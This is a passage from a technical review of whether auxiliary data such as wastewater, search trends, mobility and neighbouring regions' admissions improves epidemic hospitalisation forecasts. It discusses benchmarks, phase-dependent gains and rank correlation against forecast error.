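Wastewater cut the error by about 11% when the model had no test positivity and by 7% when it did. Test positivity alone cut it by 24%. Hill and colleagues list test positivity's gain as 14.93% because they measure it from the wastewater model instead of the model with neither. That figure is easy to mistake for the 15% gain from wastewater. It also conflicts with their statement that wastewater predicted admissions more accurately than test positivity did.

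They tested their models partly on days removed at random from the fitting period. Since each value is a seven-day average, a removed day shares most of its data with neighbouring days that stayed in. Their original model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with outcomes on such days but only 0.33 in later weeks. Including the removed days therefore makes the headline accuracy look too good, although this doesn't show that wastewater in particular benefited. The 7% is the most useful figure for an agency that has both admissions and test results, and it is close to the gains McDonald and colleagues found in most regions.

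### Data from neighbouring places

Admissions in nearby regions are another source of extra data, since infections cross borders. Thivierge and colleagues tested this by adding whether influenza had recently been rising, flat or falling in each state's neighbours. This slightly improved average accuracy in two of their three types of regression, but not in the third. In some states, including Nebraska, the extra data consistently increased the error.

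Thivierge and colleagues also tried adding the direction of the US average in place of the neighbouring states' data, and the gain was about the same. If the neighbours had helped because influenza was about to arrive from across the border, the national average should have been a poor substitute. They suggest that both kinds of data help by pulling each state's forecast towards the general trend.

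In May 2026, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder published a much larger test, *SpatialEpiBench*. They gave 11 models information about which regions border each other and tested them on 11 datasets, mostly of COVID-19. They compared these models with three methods that forecast each region from its own past: persistence, ARIMA and a simple linear model. Every method except persistence was retrained at regular intervals on the latest 100 observations, and the forecasts ran up to 28 days or four weeks ahead.

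Every method beat persistence less than half the time, including ARIMA and the linear model, which use no geographic data. During outbreaks, when a forecast of no change should do badly, all but two of the methods were significantly worse than persistence. Lyu and colleagues then added features designed for epidemics, such as calendar effects and equations for how infections spread. Choosing the best set of these features for each model and dataset cut errors by 9% on average, but the models with geographic data still did not beat those without it.

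These results compare whole models, so they cannot separate the value of the neighbours' data from the quality of the networks that used it. A neural network may simply need more than 100 observations. In a more direct test, Lyu and colleagues told TusoAI, an AI system that writes and improves scientific code, to build a better model using geography. It tried more than 250 ways of doing so in 24 hours, and the resulting model beat persistence on six of the 11 datasets. But performance often improved when the researchers removed the parts that used neighbouring regions, so the gains had come from other changes.

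This is good evidence that knowing which regions share a border adds little to a short-term forecast, but much weaker evidence about wastewater or search data, which Lyu and colleagues did not test. A neighbouring state's admissions measure the same thing as the state's own, with the same delays, so they are more likely to be redundant than a measurement taken earlier in the course of an infection.

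Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *EpiCastBench*, published the same month. They ran 15 models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, and persistence had the highest median error at every horizon. The best results came from TimesFM and Chronos-2, two models pretrained on large collections of time series from many fields.

Several differences could explain the conflict. *EpiCastBench* forecasts up to 30 days ahead for daily data, 12 weeks for weekly data and two years for monthly data, and a forecast of no change generally gets worse at longer horizons. On the influenza data in *SpatialEpiBench*, for example, every method lost to persistence one week ahead, but some slightly beat it at four weeks. The two benchmarks also use different models, and Lyu and colleagues included neither of the pretrained ones. Nobody has run both sets of models under one procedure, so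 it is unclear which difference matters most.

Persistence may be an unreliable yardstick for judging extra data, since it was the hardest baseline to beat in one benchmark and the easiest in the other. *EpiCastBench* does not show whether the series from other regions helped, because Panja and colleagues compared different models on the same data instead of running each model with and without those series. The success of the pretrained models is closer to the gains that Komodromos and colleagues got from foreign data, where the benefit came through training.

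### What a forecasting league table can show

CDC's yearly influenza challenge, FluSight, avoids many of the problems of research papers because teams must submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers forecasts of hospital admissions for every state, Washington D.C. and the nation from November 2025 to May 2026. Teams submitted 53 models, 39 of which had enough forecasts for CDC to score.

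Only 12 of the 39 models beat the persistence baseline in every jurisdiction, though the others may have beaten it in most. CDC's ensemble of the teams' forecasts was among the 12 and ranked seventh overall. A Google model ranked first, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*.

Models have also beaten persistence in real time in Germany. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that most models outperformed simple benchmarks, and that most of the differences from persistence were statistically significant once the analysis included separate age groups.

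The ranking cannot show whether the data used by the top models are worth having, because the models differ in more than their data. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists entries that include an ARIMA model from the National Institutes of Health, a branching-process model from Northeastern University and several ensembles. These also differ in their equations, the history used for training, the width of their intervals and how they combine forecasts. A model with wastewater data could rank fifth while one without it ranks fifteenth, but the first might have ranked third if its developers had left the wastewater data out.

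*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones when the target was influenza-like illness, but not consistently in the recent seasons of hospital forecasts. If even the type of model has no stable effect on how models rank, the effect of a single input will be very hard to see in the rankings.

A team could test whether the extra data helps by submitting two versions of its model each week, identical except for that data. CDC would score both on the same outcomes, and neither version could benefit from hindsight. This would take little extra work, since the team has to build the fuller version anyway.

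### Why a small gain can still matter

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a small gain over a strong baseline matters more than a large gain over a weak one. In the invented example, suppose better wastewater data reduce the augmented model's error from 90 to 84, which is only 4.5% below the autoregressive baseline's 88. Admissions are partly random, so no forecast could bring the error to zero. If the best achievable error were 70, only 18 of the baseline's 88 would be avoidable, and the wastewater data would have removed 4 of those 18, or 22%. However, nobody knows the best achievable error, so this argument can make almost any gain look substantial.

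CDC's results suggest that forecasts can still improve on a strong baseline. The ensemble's prediction intervals captured neither the rise in admissions in late December 2025 nor the fall in mid-January. Past admissions contain limited information about a turn that has not yet started, and a series that turns earlier could in principle supply more. The sceptics' evidence shows that many additions have failed to do this, but it doesn't rule out that others could succeed.

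Whether a small gain is worthwhile also depends on its cost. Hill and colleagues put the cost of a wastewater sample in New York at $225, including shipping. Sampling all 109 plants once a week would therefore cost about $1.3 million a year, which is a lot to pay for a 7% better forecast if the samples have no other use. If the state already collects them for other reasons, such as watching for polio, adding the data to the forecast takes only some staff time, and even a 2% improvement might justify that.

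The strength of the baseline can also change. An autoregressive model is hard to beat while hospitals report promptly and completely. If reporting becomes slower or patchier, past admissions predict future ones less well, and an independent series can add more. Hill and colleagues make a similar case for wastewater as a substitute when clinical testing declines. An agency might reasonably keep a series that adds almost nothing today in case reporting gets worse, provided it doesn't let the series make current forecasts worse.

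Finally, a small average effect can hide large effects that cancel out. In Thivierge and colleagues' results for the 2016–17 season, adding spatial data made the forecasts much more accurate when influenza was most intense and much less accurate just after the peak.

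## The view that extra data helps only in some periods

Some forecasters think that an average over all forecast dates hides whether the extra data helps, because the link between the auxiliary series and the target series changes over time. Wastewater data might signal a surge early and then add nothing for months. An advantage over the baseline that changes in size or sign over time is called time-varying skill.

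The average loss difference, $\bar{d}$, depends on how much of the evaluation window each phase takes up:

$$\bar{d} = w_{\text{rising}}\,d_{\text{rising}} + w_{\text{flat}}\,d_{\text{flat}} + w_{\text{falling}}\,d_{\text{falling}}$$

Each $w$ is the share of forecasts in a phase, and each $d$ is the average loss difference in that phase. Suppose wastewater data cut the error by 10 admissions in rising weeks and increase it by 3 in all others. If a quarter of the weeks are rising, the average gain is 0.25 admissions, and the agency concludes that the data are useless. If half are rising, the average gain is 3.5. The average gain could therefore differ between two studies even if the data had the same effect in each phase.

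Velichko and Mahmoud found real averages that mislead in this way. They compared forecasts with and without search data in many overlapping 400-day windows, fitting the models on the first 60% of each window and scoring them on the rest. Worldwide searches for "loss of smell" reduced the error of case forecasts by about 1.6% on average but helped in only 31% of the windows. US searches for "covid symptoms" improved forecasts of the number of hospital patients in 57% of the windows but increased the average error by about 1.7%.

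### Changes in testing and reporting

A model learns from its training window how many cases or admissions usually follow a given amount of virus in wastewater. If that relationship changes, the model keeps using the old one until its training window includes enough new data.

This happened in the United States in 2022, when free home tests became available and most people who used them did not report the results. Boehm, Wolfe and colleagues (2023), in *Divergence of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 and reported laboratory-confirmed COVID-19…*, studied daily samples from three treatment plants in northern California. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of virus concentration and reported cases, and allowed the line to change on 1 May 2022. In Sacramento the slope stayed about the same, but the intercept fell from −0.26 to −0.87, so the same amount of virus corresponded to far fewer reported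 cases. The line also shifted at the other two plants.

The relationship between virus concentration and test positivity showed no such break. This suggests that fewer infected people were taking laboratory tests, rather than that each was shedding more virus. A model fitted before May 2022 would have predicted too many reported cases from the wastewater readings. The autoregressive baseline would have been less affected, since under-reporting lowers both its inputs and the outcome it predicts.

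In *Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US*, Varkila, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2023) found a similar decline across 268 counties. They tested how well wastewater levels identified weeks when a county reported at least 200 new cases per 100,000 people. The area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.95 in the first quarter of 2022 to 0.84 in the second and 0.72 in the third.

Varkila and colleagues' AUC figures don't show whether wastewater lost much of its value for forecasting, because they measure how closely wastewater matched reported cases, not the loss difference. The researchers also checked how well current case and admission rates identified high rates two weeks later, and those predictions got worse over the same period. If the baseline gets worse along with the auxiliary series, the gain from adding that series could shrink or grow.

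### News coverage that drives searches

Searches for loss of smell can rise before or after cases do. An infected person may lose their sense of smell and search for the symptom before taking a test, in which case searches rise first. Searches prompted by news of rising cases come later. Velichko and Mahmoud review earlier work in which searches came one to three weeks before cases in some periods and countries. In others, searches coincided with cases or followed them, especially after heavy media coverage.

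In their own tests of eight pairs of search terms and outcomes, US searches for loss of smell improved case forecasts the most. The searches cut forecast error by about 10% on average, with reductions ranging from 1.4% one day ahead to about 18% two weeks ahead, but they helped in only 64% of the windows.

The 64% figure is less reliable than it seems because neighbouring windows share 399 of their 400 days, and the whole record covers 1,227 days, enough for only three windows that don't overlap. The comparison shows that the most useful search term in the study was unhelpful for long stretches, but it cannot show that news coverage caused the failures, because the data include no measure of it.

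### New variants and immunity

Wastewater reflects how many people are infected, whereas admissions also depend on how ill those people become. If 2% of infected people need hospital care and immunity lowers that to 1%, the same wastewater reading should correspond to half as many admissions. A more severe variant has the opposite effect.

Wang and colleagues blamed a combination of Omicron's mildness and home testing when case data from other states made their forecasts worse. The match between wastewater data and later hospital admissions also weakened during 2022 in the counties Varkila and colleagues studied. They suggest immunity, milder strains and reduced routine testing in hospitals as possible reasons.

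These causes are hard to separate because they occurred at nearly the same time. *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Rural Kentucky, 2021–2023* reports that the correlation between wastewater and cases in ten communities was strongest while the Delta variant was dominant. From May 2022, a model based on wastewater estimated more cases than the authorities recorded. Delta's dominance ended shortly before home tests became common, so either change could explain the weaker correlation.

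### Behaviour that stops tracking infection

Mobility data from mobile phones seemed very promising in the spring of 2020, when travel and infections both fell sharply. In *It's complicated*, Jewell, Futoma and colleagues (2021) examined whether the link between the two lasted. They modelled weekly growth in infections in 2,951 US counties from February 2020 to February 2021, and let the effect of mobility differ between groups of nearby counties and between four 13-week periods. In the most populous counties, the link was strong at first and then weakened considerably.

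How much people moved around indicated how often they met fairly well during the first lockdowns, but less well later. Jewell and colleagues found that mobility measures from Google and from the data company SafeGraph tracked each other closely from March to June 2020 but diverged afterwards. The measures had apparently started to capture different kinds of movement, and perhaps neither reflected risky contact well.

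In their comparison of New York with Green Bay, Wisconsin, mobility had its strongest link with infections early on in New York and later in the year in Green Bay. A model that gave each place a single effect for the whole year produced almost identical estimates for the two, which hid this difference in timing. Allowing the effect to change over time raised the share of variation the model explained from 20% to 26% nationally, and from 30% to 40% in the Northeast.

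These figures describe how well the model fitted past data, and Jewell and colleagues did not test forecasts. They also warn against making the model too flexible, because when they let the effect of mobility vary freely every month, the estimates swung widely and the model appeared to be fitting noise. Anyone who looks for a changing relationship in a short, noisy record is likely to find one.

### Noise at low prevalence, and flat stretches

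A wastewater measurement that is off by 30% can still reveal a doubling of infections, but it gives little information about a 10% rise. Measurement error can therefore hide the trend when the disease is rare and changes are small.

In Virginia, Adiga and colleagues measured how regular each series was by checking how often runs of three or four values fell into the same order, such as rising throughout. Wastewater was much less regular than admissions, although smoothing made it more regular. Search data have a related problem because Google adds random noise to its published figures to protect privacy. It also withholds a value when the noise is large compared with the number of searches. McDonald and colleagues had search figures for an average of only 105 of their 306 regions, and entered zero for the rest.

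This problem is worst in small places. *Statistical Relationship Between Wastewater Data and Case Notifications for COVID-19 Surveillance* covers US counties from July 2020 to March 2023 and reports that wastewater predicted cases less well in rural counties and in those with few people. But the paper's finding compares places rather than periods, and the evidence that noise makes a series less useful specifically in quiet weeks is weaker than the argument for it.

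Forecasts can also be hard to improve when admissions are flat. If admissions stay near 100 for two months, a baseline that predicts 100 is almost right, and an extra data series can do little except add error. Adiga and colleagues give this as one reason their ARIMA model, which used only past admissions, performed well on plateaus. However, McDonald and colleagues found that flat periods were among the times when extra data helped.

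### Leads that moved between waves in England

Several of these causes acted together in England. In *Understanding the leading indicators of hospital admissions from COVID-19 across successive waves*, Mellor, Overton and colleagues (2023) looked for data that changed before admissions did at 121 National Health Service (NHS) Trusts, which are local groups of hospitals. They studied the three Omicron waves between late 2021 and August 2022, using data from Google searches, queries to the NHS 111 advice service, home-test results, the NHS COVID-19 app and ZOE, an app on which people reported symptoms.

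Searches and NHS 111 queries led admissions in most places, typically by 5 to 20 days, but no source had a stable lead. Home-test results lagged behind admissions in the first wave and had their clearest lead in the second, when the link between NHS 111 queries and admissions weakened. ZOE reports led admissions by more than ten days in the first wave and by less in the second, probably because fewer people were using the app. Within a single wave, a source that led admissions at one Trust could lag behind them at another.

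Mellor and colleagues name testing policy, media interest and app use as likely reasons why extra data helps only in some periods. For example, free home testing for everyone ended on 1 April 2022. They conclude that a source that improved forecasts in the last wave may not do so in the next, and recommend using several sources with a range of lags.

The estimated lead also depended on the method. In the second wave, searches for rarer symptoms led by more than ten days according to dynamic time warping, which stretches one curve to match another, but by less according to lagged correlation. Mellor and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of forecasts with and without each source, so their results show that leads change but not how much those changes affect the accuracy of an agency's forecasts.

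The lead from extra data may also be short compared with the forecast horizon. Schenk, Rauch and colleagues (2024), in *SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in US wastewater*, found that wastewater levels led admissions by 2 to 12 days in 2023–24. A four-week forecast has to extrapolate over the remaining two weeks or more.

### Wastewater in Virginia, phase by phase

Adiga and colleagues designed their Virginia study around the changing link between virus levels in wastewater and hospital admissions. They forecast admissions for the state and its five health regions. For each treatment plant, they calculated how far the virus concentration was above the plant's usual low level. They then took the median across the plants in each region and smoothed the result.

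To find out whether wastewater or admissions was leading, Adiga and colleagues applied a version of Granger's test to a short window of recent weeks and moved the window forward a week at a time. Their augmented model predicted admissions from two past values of each series. They shuffled the wastewater values many times, refitted the model each time and counted how often the shuffled data produced a link as strong as the real one. They then swapped the two series to test whether admissions predicted wastewater.

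During surges, virus levels in wastewater often changed before hospital admissions did, mostly by one or two weeks. At other times the link weakened, ran in both directions, or reversed, with admissions changing first. A reversal can occur because infected people can keep shedding virus for some time, so wastewater levels may still be high when new admissions have begun to fall.

The test has weaknesses. The windows were 10 to 16 weeks long, and a 12-week window leaves only ten usable weeks to estimate five coefficients. Shuffling destroys the smoothness of the wastewater series, so two smooth curves that move together by chance can look more closely linked than they are. The test also measures fit inside the window, and a better fit there does not guarantee better forecasts beyond it.

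The forecasts provide stronger evidence. The table shows how often the 95% prediction interval contained the outcome four weeks ahead. ARIMAX adds smoothed wastewater data to the ARIMA model, and the vector autoregression uses the same data. The last row pools the three phases.

| Phase | Forecasts | ARIMA | ARIMAX | Vector autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 167 | 43.1% | 43.7% | 65.9% |
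| Plateau | 28 | 64.3% | 32.1% | 82.1% |
| Decline | 225 | 56.0% | 43.1% | 72.9% |
| All | 420 | 51.4% | 42.6% | 70.7% |

The vector autoregression has its largest advantage over ARIMA in surges, at 23 percentage points, but it also leads by 17 points in declines and 18 on plateaus. If wastewater data were responsible for the whole advantage, they would have helped in every phase, though somewhat more in surges.

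The plateau row covers only 28 forecasts. The 18-point difference is a difference of five forecasts (23 against 18), and neighbouring weeks and regions are not independent of each other. Adiga and colleagues describe ARIMA as competitive with the vector autoregression on plateaus.

The ARIMAX results cast doubt on the idea that wastewater data helps in surges. ARIMAX used the same wastewater data as the vector autoregression, yet it barely improved on ARIMA in surges and did much worse on plateaus and in declines. The 22-point gap between the two wastewater models in surges must therefore come from differences in the models' form.

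Adiga and colleagues explain that to forecast several weeks ahead, ARIMAX must first predict future wastewater values, and the errors in those predictions carry over into the admissions forecast. That may be right, and wastewater data may help only a model that handles them well. But the study did not run the vector autoregression without wastewater data, so the model's form alone might explain its advantage.

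Wider intervals alone probably do not explain the vector autoregression's success, because it also had the best weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises width, in the months after the US public health emergency ended in May 2023. Its wastewater coefficients grew when admissions were rising, so it relied more on wastewater in surges. Neither result shows how much less accurate the model would be without wastewater data. The forecasts were still not good, since even the vector autoregression's 95% intervals missed about a third of surge outcomes, when they should miss one in twenty.

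Adiga and colleagues also cite a wastewater model for six US cities that forecast categories of hospital demand, and of the trend in admissions, one to three weeks ahead. Its developers scored it separately at change points, the weeks when a city moved from one category to another, and it did worse there than overall. Removing wastewater data made the forecasts less accurate, but the developers measured this over all weeks together. The result supports wastewater data as a useful input but doesn't show that it helps at change points.

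### The opposite pattern in the United States in 2020

McDonald and colleagues also split their results by phase and found that extra data helped least when cases were rising. They called a period rising if cases had grown by at least 25% in a week (their hotspot threshold), falling if cases were down by more than 20%, and flat otherwise. Most of the five auxiliary series improved forecasts in flat or falling periods. In rising periods, only Google searches beat the autoregressive baseline on average. The two series on doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms led to some particularly bad forecasts in flat and rising periods.

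Only about 27% of region-days met the definition of rising, so the study's modest overall gain came mainly from the other 73%. The pattern was not perfectly regular. McDonald and colleagues report that the survey and search series improved accuracy considerably as cases rose in July 2020, and that all five series did much better than the baseline in the downturn that followed. In October, the baseline did better than the models with extra data. When the models predicted hotspots instead of case rates, the survey helped in rising periods as well.

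The autoregressive baseline's errors explain part of this. It tended to predict too few cases during rises and too many during declines. During declines, it did worse than even the persistence baseline, so there was an obvious error for the extra data to correct, and forecasts improved most when the extra data lowered the central estimate. During rises, it already beat persistence by a wide margin and was harder to improve.

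McDonald and colleagues also tested whether a series helped more when it was running ahead of cases. For each region and target date, they took the latest 56 days and correlated the auxiliary series with cases 1 to 15 days later. Their score, $L$, adds up the correlations that are too large to be likely by chance:

$$L = \sum_{a=1}^{15} r_a \quad \text{counting only } r_a > \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{56}} \approx 0.26$$

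Here $r_a$ is the correlation when the auxiliary series leads by $a$ days. The 56 days match the data a 21-day forecast needs: 21 days for training, 21 for the outcomes to arrive and 14 for the oldest lag. In the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, on 28 September 2020, one symptom series had significant correlations at leads of three, four and five days, so its score was the sum of those three correlations.

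The auxiliary series led cases more strongly in flat and falling periods than in rising ones. Adiga and colleagues found the reverse with wastewater, which led most often in surges. Higher scores went with larger gains, most clearly in falling periods and least clearly in rising ones, but the relationship was weak. When the score was modified to subtract the correlations at which the series lags behind cases, its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.3 in every phase.

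### Possible reasons for the disagreement

One study forecasts hospital admissions and the other forecasts cases. Admissions come later in an illness than positive tests, so another data series has more time to change before they do. Wastewater could therefore lead admissions in a surge even if insurance claims did not lead cases.

Delays could matter too. Claims arrived three to five days late and were still incomplete, whereas case counts arrived after one day. In a fast rise, that is enough to cancel a short lead. McDonald and colleagues used the search data without its real delay, so an agency working in real time might not have seen the gain that search data gave in rising periods.

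The strength of the baseline is another plausible reason. McDonald and colleagues' pooled baseline could use data from the whole country to estimate how fast cases were growing. Adiga and colleagues fitted ARIMA to each series separately, using only a few months of weekly data. That baseline performed poorly in surges, leaving more room for another model to do better.

The definitions of a phase also differ. Adiga and colleagues approximated the admissions curve with straight segments and called a segment a surge if admissions rose enough between its start and end. If admissions grew by 10% a week, McDonald and colleagues' rule would label every week flat, but after four weeks admissions would be up by 46%, which could easily count as a surge in Virginia. Some of the gains that McDonald and colleagues found in flat periods may therefore have occurred during slow rises. Both rules also use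 data from after the forecast date, so an agency could not have applied them at the time.

The effect of the era is harder to assess. By the time of the Virginia study, vaccines, home tests and new variants had changed the relationship between infections, cases and admissions. No study has tested the same data series and model in both periods, so any estimate of the era's effect is a guess.

Much of the conflict over surges disappears when the vector autoregression is excluded. Adding wastewater data to ARIMA barely helped in surges, and most of McDonald and colleagues' series did not help in rises. The results still conflict for declines, where wastewater data worsened ARIMA's coverage but the 2020 series improved forecasts. The genetic data that Osthus and colleagues used also did well near peaks and in declines, which is closer to the 2020 results than to the Virginia ones.

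The claim that wastewater is most useful in surges therefore depends heavily on the vector autoregression. Adiga and colleagues published their code and data, so anyone could rerun that model without wastewater and score both versions under each definition of a phase.

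## Whether rank correlation or forecast error should decide

The choice of measure can also change the answer. Most of the gains described so far are reductions in forecast error, but some studies report the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If wastewater data raise the correlation between predicted and actual admissions but also increase the average error, an agency will add the data only if it judges by correlation.

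### Spearman's coefficient and the gain at each horizon

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of two sets of numbers and ignores their size. To score a forecast, rank the weeks from the lowest outcome to the highest, rank them again by forecast, and take the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of week $i$. Over $n$ weeks, the coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

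It equals 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The formula holds only when no values tie. If some do, each takes the average of the ranks they share, and the coefficient is then the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. (Pearson's coefficient is the ordinary correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line.)

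The rank-correlation gain at horizon $h$ is the augmented model's coefficient minus the baseline's:

$$G_h = \rho(\hat{y}^{\,\text{aug}}_{t+h},\, y_{t+h}) - \rho(\hat{y}^{\,\text{base}}_{t+h},\, y_{t+h})$$

Both terms use the same weeks and the same outcomes, and a positive gain favours the extra data.

### Over time, across places or pooled

An agency with forecasts for several places can calculate the coefficient in three ways. Calculating it over time within one place measures how well the forecast ranks that place's weeks. Calculating it across places on one date measures how well the forecast picks out the worst-hit places. Pooling every place and date mixes the two.

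Suppose a small state has 100, 110 and 120 admissions in three successive weeks, while a large state has 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200. The forecasts are 120, 110 and 100 for the small state and 1,200, 1,100 and 1,000 for the large one. Within each state, the rank correlation over time is −1, because the forecasts fall while admissions rise. Across the two states, it is 1 on every date, because the large state always has more admissions and a higher forecast. Pooling all six pairs of forecasts and admissions gives 0.54. With 50 states that had the same error and whose ranges didn't overlap, the pooled correlation would be above 0.99. Dividing by population reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some places have persistently higher rates than others.

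The series that looks best can depend on whether rank correlation is computed across places or over time. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared five indicators with case rates in 956 US counties over a year. Across counties on a single date, the survey estimate of people who knew someone sick nearby usually had the highest rank correlation. Over time within a county, insurance claims for confirmed COVID-19 did best.

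The correlations across counties fell for many of the indicators in February 2021, when cases were dropping sharply. The correlation between current cases and cases one to three weeks earlier also fell, so the indicators had not deteriorated. Reinhart and colleagues think case rates had become more alike across counties, which makes counties harder to rank.

A pooled figure can also hide relationships that cancel each other out. *Towards using Tweet sentiment for infectious disease detection* (Stassinos, Anderson and Züfle, 2025) compared the tone of tweets about COVID-19 with case rates, by US county and week. The pooled Pearson correlation was −0.06, but the correlation across counties was weakly positive in spring 2020 and about −0.15 that summer. Over time within counties, the correlation was negative in the East and positive in the West.

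For an agency that forecasts one state's admissions, the relevant calculation is the one over time.

### The case for rank correlation

Some decisions depend only on how places rank. A national agency with ten mobile testing units needs to know which ten states will be worst hit, and a forecast that is 30% too high everywhere would still identify them. *Modelling the propagation of infectious disease via transportation networks* (Bansal and Graham, 2022) describes a model for this kind of targeting, built from travel data in Italy and the New York area. The model produces a relative index of infection for each province or county, not a number of cases, so its error in cases can't be calculated. Bansal and Graham instead judged the index by its correlation with later cases across places.

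Rank correlation also resists outliers. On 12 February 2020, reported cases in Hubei, China, jumped because the authorities had loosened the diagnostic criteria. One such day can dominate a squared error or a Pearson correlation, but in a ranking it can only be the highest day, however large the jump.

Rank correlation can also compare series that are on different scales or are related by a curve instead of a straight line. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* uses it for this reason to compare England's estimated reproduction number with the growth of cases, admissions and deaths. Komodromos and colleagues used it alongside Pearson's coefficient to compare Cyprus's epidemic with those of other countries. They suggest that where the two coefficients differ, two countries' waves may have a similar order in time even though their sizes aren't proportional.

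Forecast error also has a weakness. If a wave might peak in either week 3 or week 5, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two possibilities, a low, broad hump that resembles neither. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) argue in *Expectations vs. Realities* that scoring forecasts several steps ahead by squared error can mislead when the future is uncertain in this way.

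### What the order leaves out

Here are two invented forecasts of weekly admissions:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 15 | | |
| Forecast A | 20 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Forecast B | 12 | 18 | 33 | 34 | 14 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

Forecast A is always double the outcome, so it gets the order right and has a rank correlation of 1. Forecast B is close every week but wrongly puts week 4 slightly above week 3. Those two weeks each have a rank difference of 1, so its rank correlation is $1 - 6 \times 2/(5 \times 24) = 0.9$. An agency choosing by rank correlation would pick forecast A, even though its error is seven times as large as forecast B's.

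Anyone who knew that forecast A was double the true value could halve it and have a perfect forecast. Pincheira and Hardy (2021), in *The Mean Squared Prediction Error Paradox*, show that this kind of correctable error allows the two measures to disagree. They call a forecast efficient if its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the forecast. The forecast with the lower squared error can have the lower Pearson correlation only if at least one of the two forecasts is inefficient.

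The algebra is short. Write $r$ for the Pearson correlation, $\sigma_{\hat{y}}$ and $\sigma_y$ for the standard deviations of the forecasts and outcomes, and $b$ for the average error. Then

$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \sigma_{\hat{y}}^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2r\,\sigma_{\hat{y}}\,\sigma_y$$

The correlation appears in only one of the four terms. For an efficient forecast, $b = 0$ and $\sigma_{\hat{y}} = r\sigma_y$, so the expression reduces to $\sigma_y^2(1-r^2)$, and error falls as a positive correlation rises. Correlation therefore measures how good a forecast could be after the best possible rescaling. An agency can do that rescaling only if it knows the right factor beforehand and the factor stays the same.

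This disagreement occurs in practice. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, estimated the current week's influenza-like illness in the US from CDC reports up to the week before. One of their models was an autoregression on three past values, and another added the Google Flu Trends estimate to it. They refitted both every week on the latest two years of data, so the models form a matched pair. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) relative to persistence and the Pearson correlation with CDC's figures.

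| Season | RMSE without Google | RMSE with Google | Correlation without | Correlation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.794 | 0.602 | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| 2011–12 | 1.051 | 1.382 | 0.877 | 0.879 |
| 2012–13 | 1.191 | 1.279 | 0.903 | 0.929 |
| 2013–14 | 0.969 | 0.993 | 0.927 | 0.945 |
| 2014–15 | 0.928 | 0.906 | 0.945 | 0.957 |

Adding Google's estimate raised the correlation in all five seasons but also increased the error in three of them. This is probably because Google's estimates rose and fell at about the right times but were often much too high. Overestimates of this kind would not lower Spearman's coefficient either.

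Correlation and error can conflict even more when whole models are compared. In *EINNs*, Rodríguez, Cui and colleagues (2022) forecast COVID-19 deaths for the US and 47 states up to eight weeks ahead. A set of equations for how infection spreads had the highest correlation with the actual trend, 0.53, compared with 0.46 for their neural network. But the equations' error was more than four times the network's at one to four weeks ahead and about eight times at five to eight weeks.

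Prediction intervals also have no effect on rank correlation. If a model forecasts 80 admissions, widening the interval from 70 to 90 to one of 10 to 500 leaves the rank correlation unchanged. The weighted interval score (WIS) penalises intervals that are too wide and intervals that miss the observed value.

Rank correlation is undefined for a constant forecast, because the forecast values have no order to compare. If weekly admissions are 98, 101, 100, 99 and 102, a forecast of 100 every week has an excellent average error of 1.2 but no rank correlation. A forecast that varies slightly has a rank correlation, but when admissions are this flat, the correlation mostly measures whether the forecaster guessed the noise.

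### Shared waves and week-to-week changes

Almost any forecast correlates well with the outcome over a whole epidemic wave. In the US influenza data, the persistence baseline only repeats last week's level, yet its correlation with the outcome from 2009 to 2015 was 0.961, because levels in consecutive weeks are both high in winter and both low in summer. A model with extra data can exceed that correlation by at most 0.039.

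*Multi-source COVID-19 surveillance in Fujian, China* gives a similar example using rank correlation. Test positivity in the general population had a correlation of 0.925 with positivity in selected hospitals in the same week and 0.931 with hospital positivity a week earlier. The study treats this difference as negligible. Both series change slowly, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the hospitals gave a week's warning.

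A partial remedy is to correlate changes instead of levels. Yang, Santillana and Kou define the correlation of increments as

$$\text{corr}(\hat{y}_t - \hat{y}_{t-1},\; y_t - y_{t-1})$$

By this measure, the persistence baseline's score drops from 0.961 to 0.436. It stays above zero because influenza tends to rise for several weeks in a row, so last week's change partly predicts this week's. Google Flu Trends, used alone, scored 0.706. In the matched pair, adding Google's estimate raised the correlation of changes in every season, for example from 0.011 to 0.141 in 2012–13. This is decent evidence that searches contained information about turns in the epidemic that three past values did not.

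However, correlating changes doesn't measure whether a forecast's values are the right size. In 2012–13, Google Flu Trends alone had a correlation of 0.502 on changes, compared with 0.134 for persistence, but its RMSE was 4.45 times that of persistence. In the invented example above, forecasts A and B both have a rank correlation of 1 on changes, so this measure can't distinguish them. Correlating changes is also unreliable in quiet periods, when most of the week-to-week change is noise.

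For forecasts several weeks ahead, a change can also be defined as the rise from the last observed value. The predicted rise, $\hat{y}_{t+h} - y_t$, is then compared with the actual rise, $y_{t+h} - y_t$. This is closer to what an agency wants to know on the forecast date. The two definitions can give very different correlations. Persistence always predicts a rise of zero, so its correlation is undefined under the second definition.

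### Internet data in China's first wave

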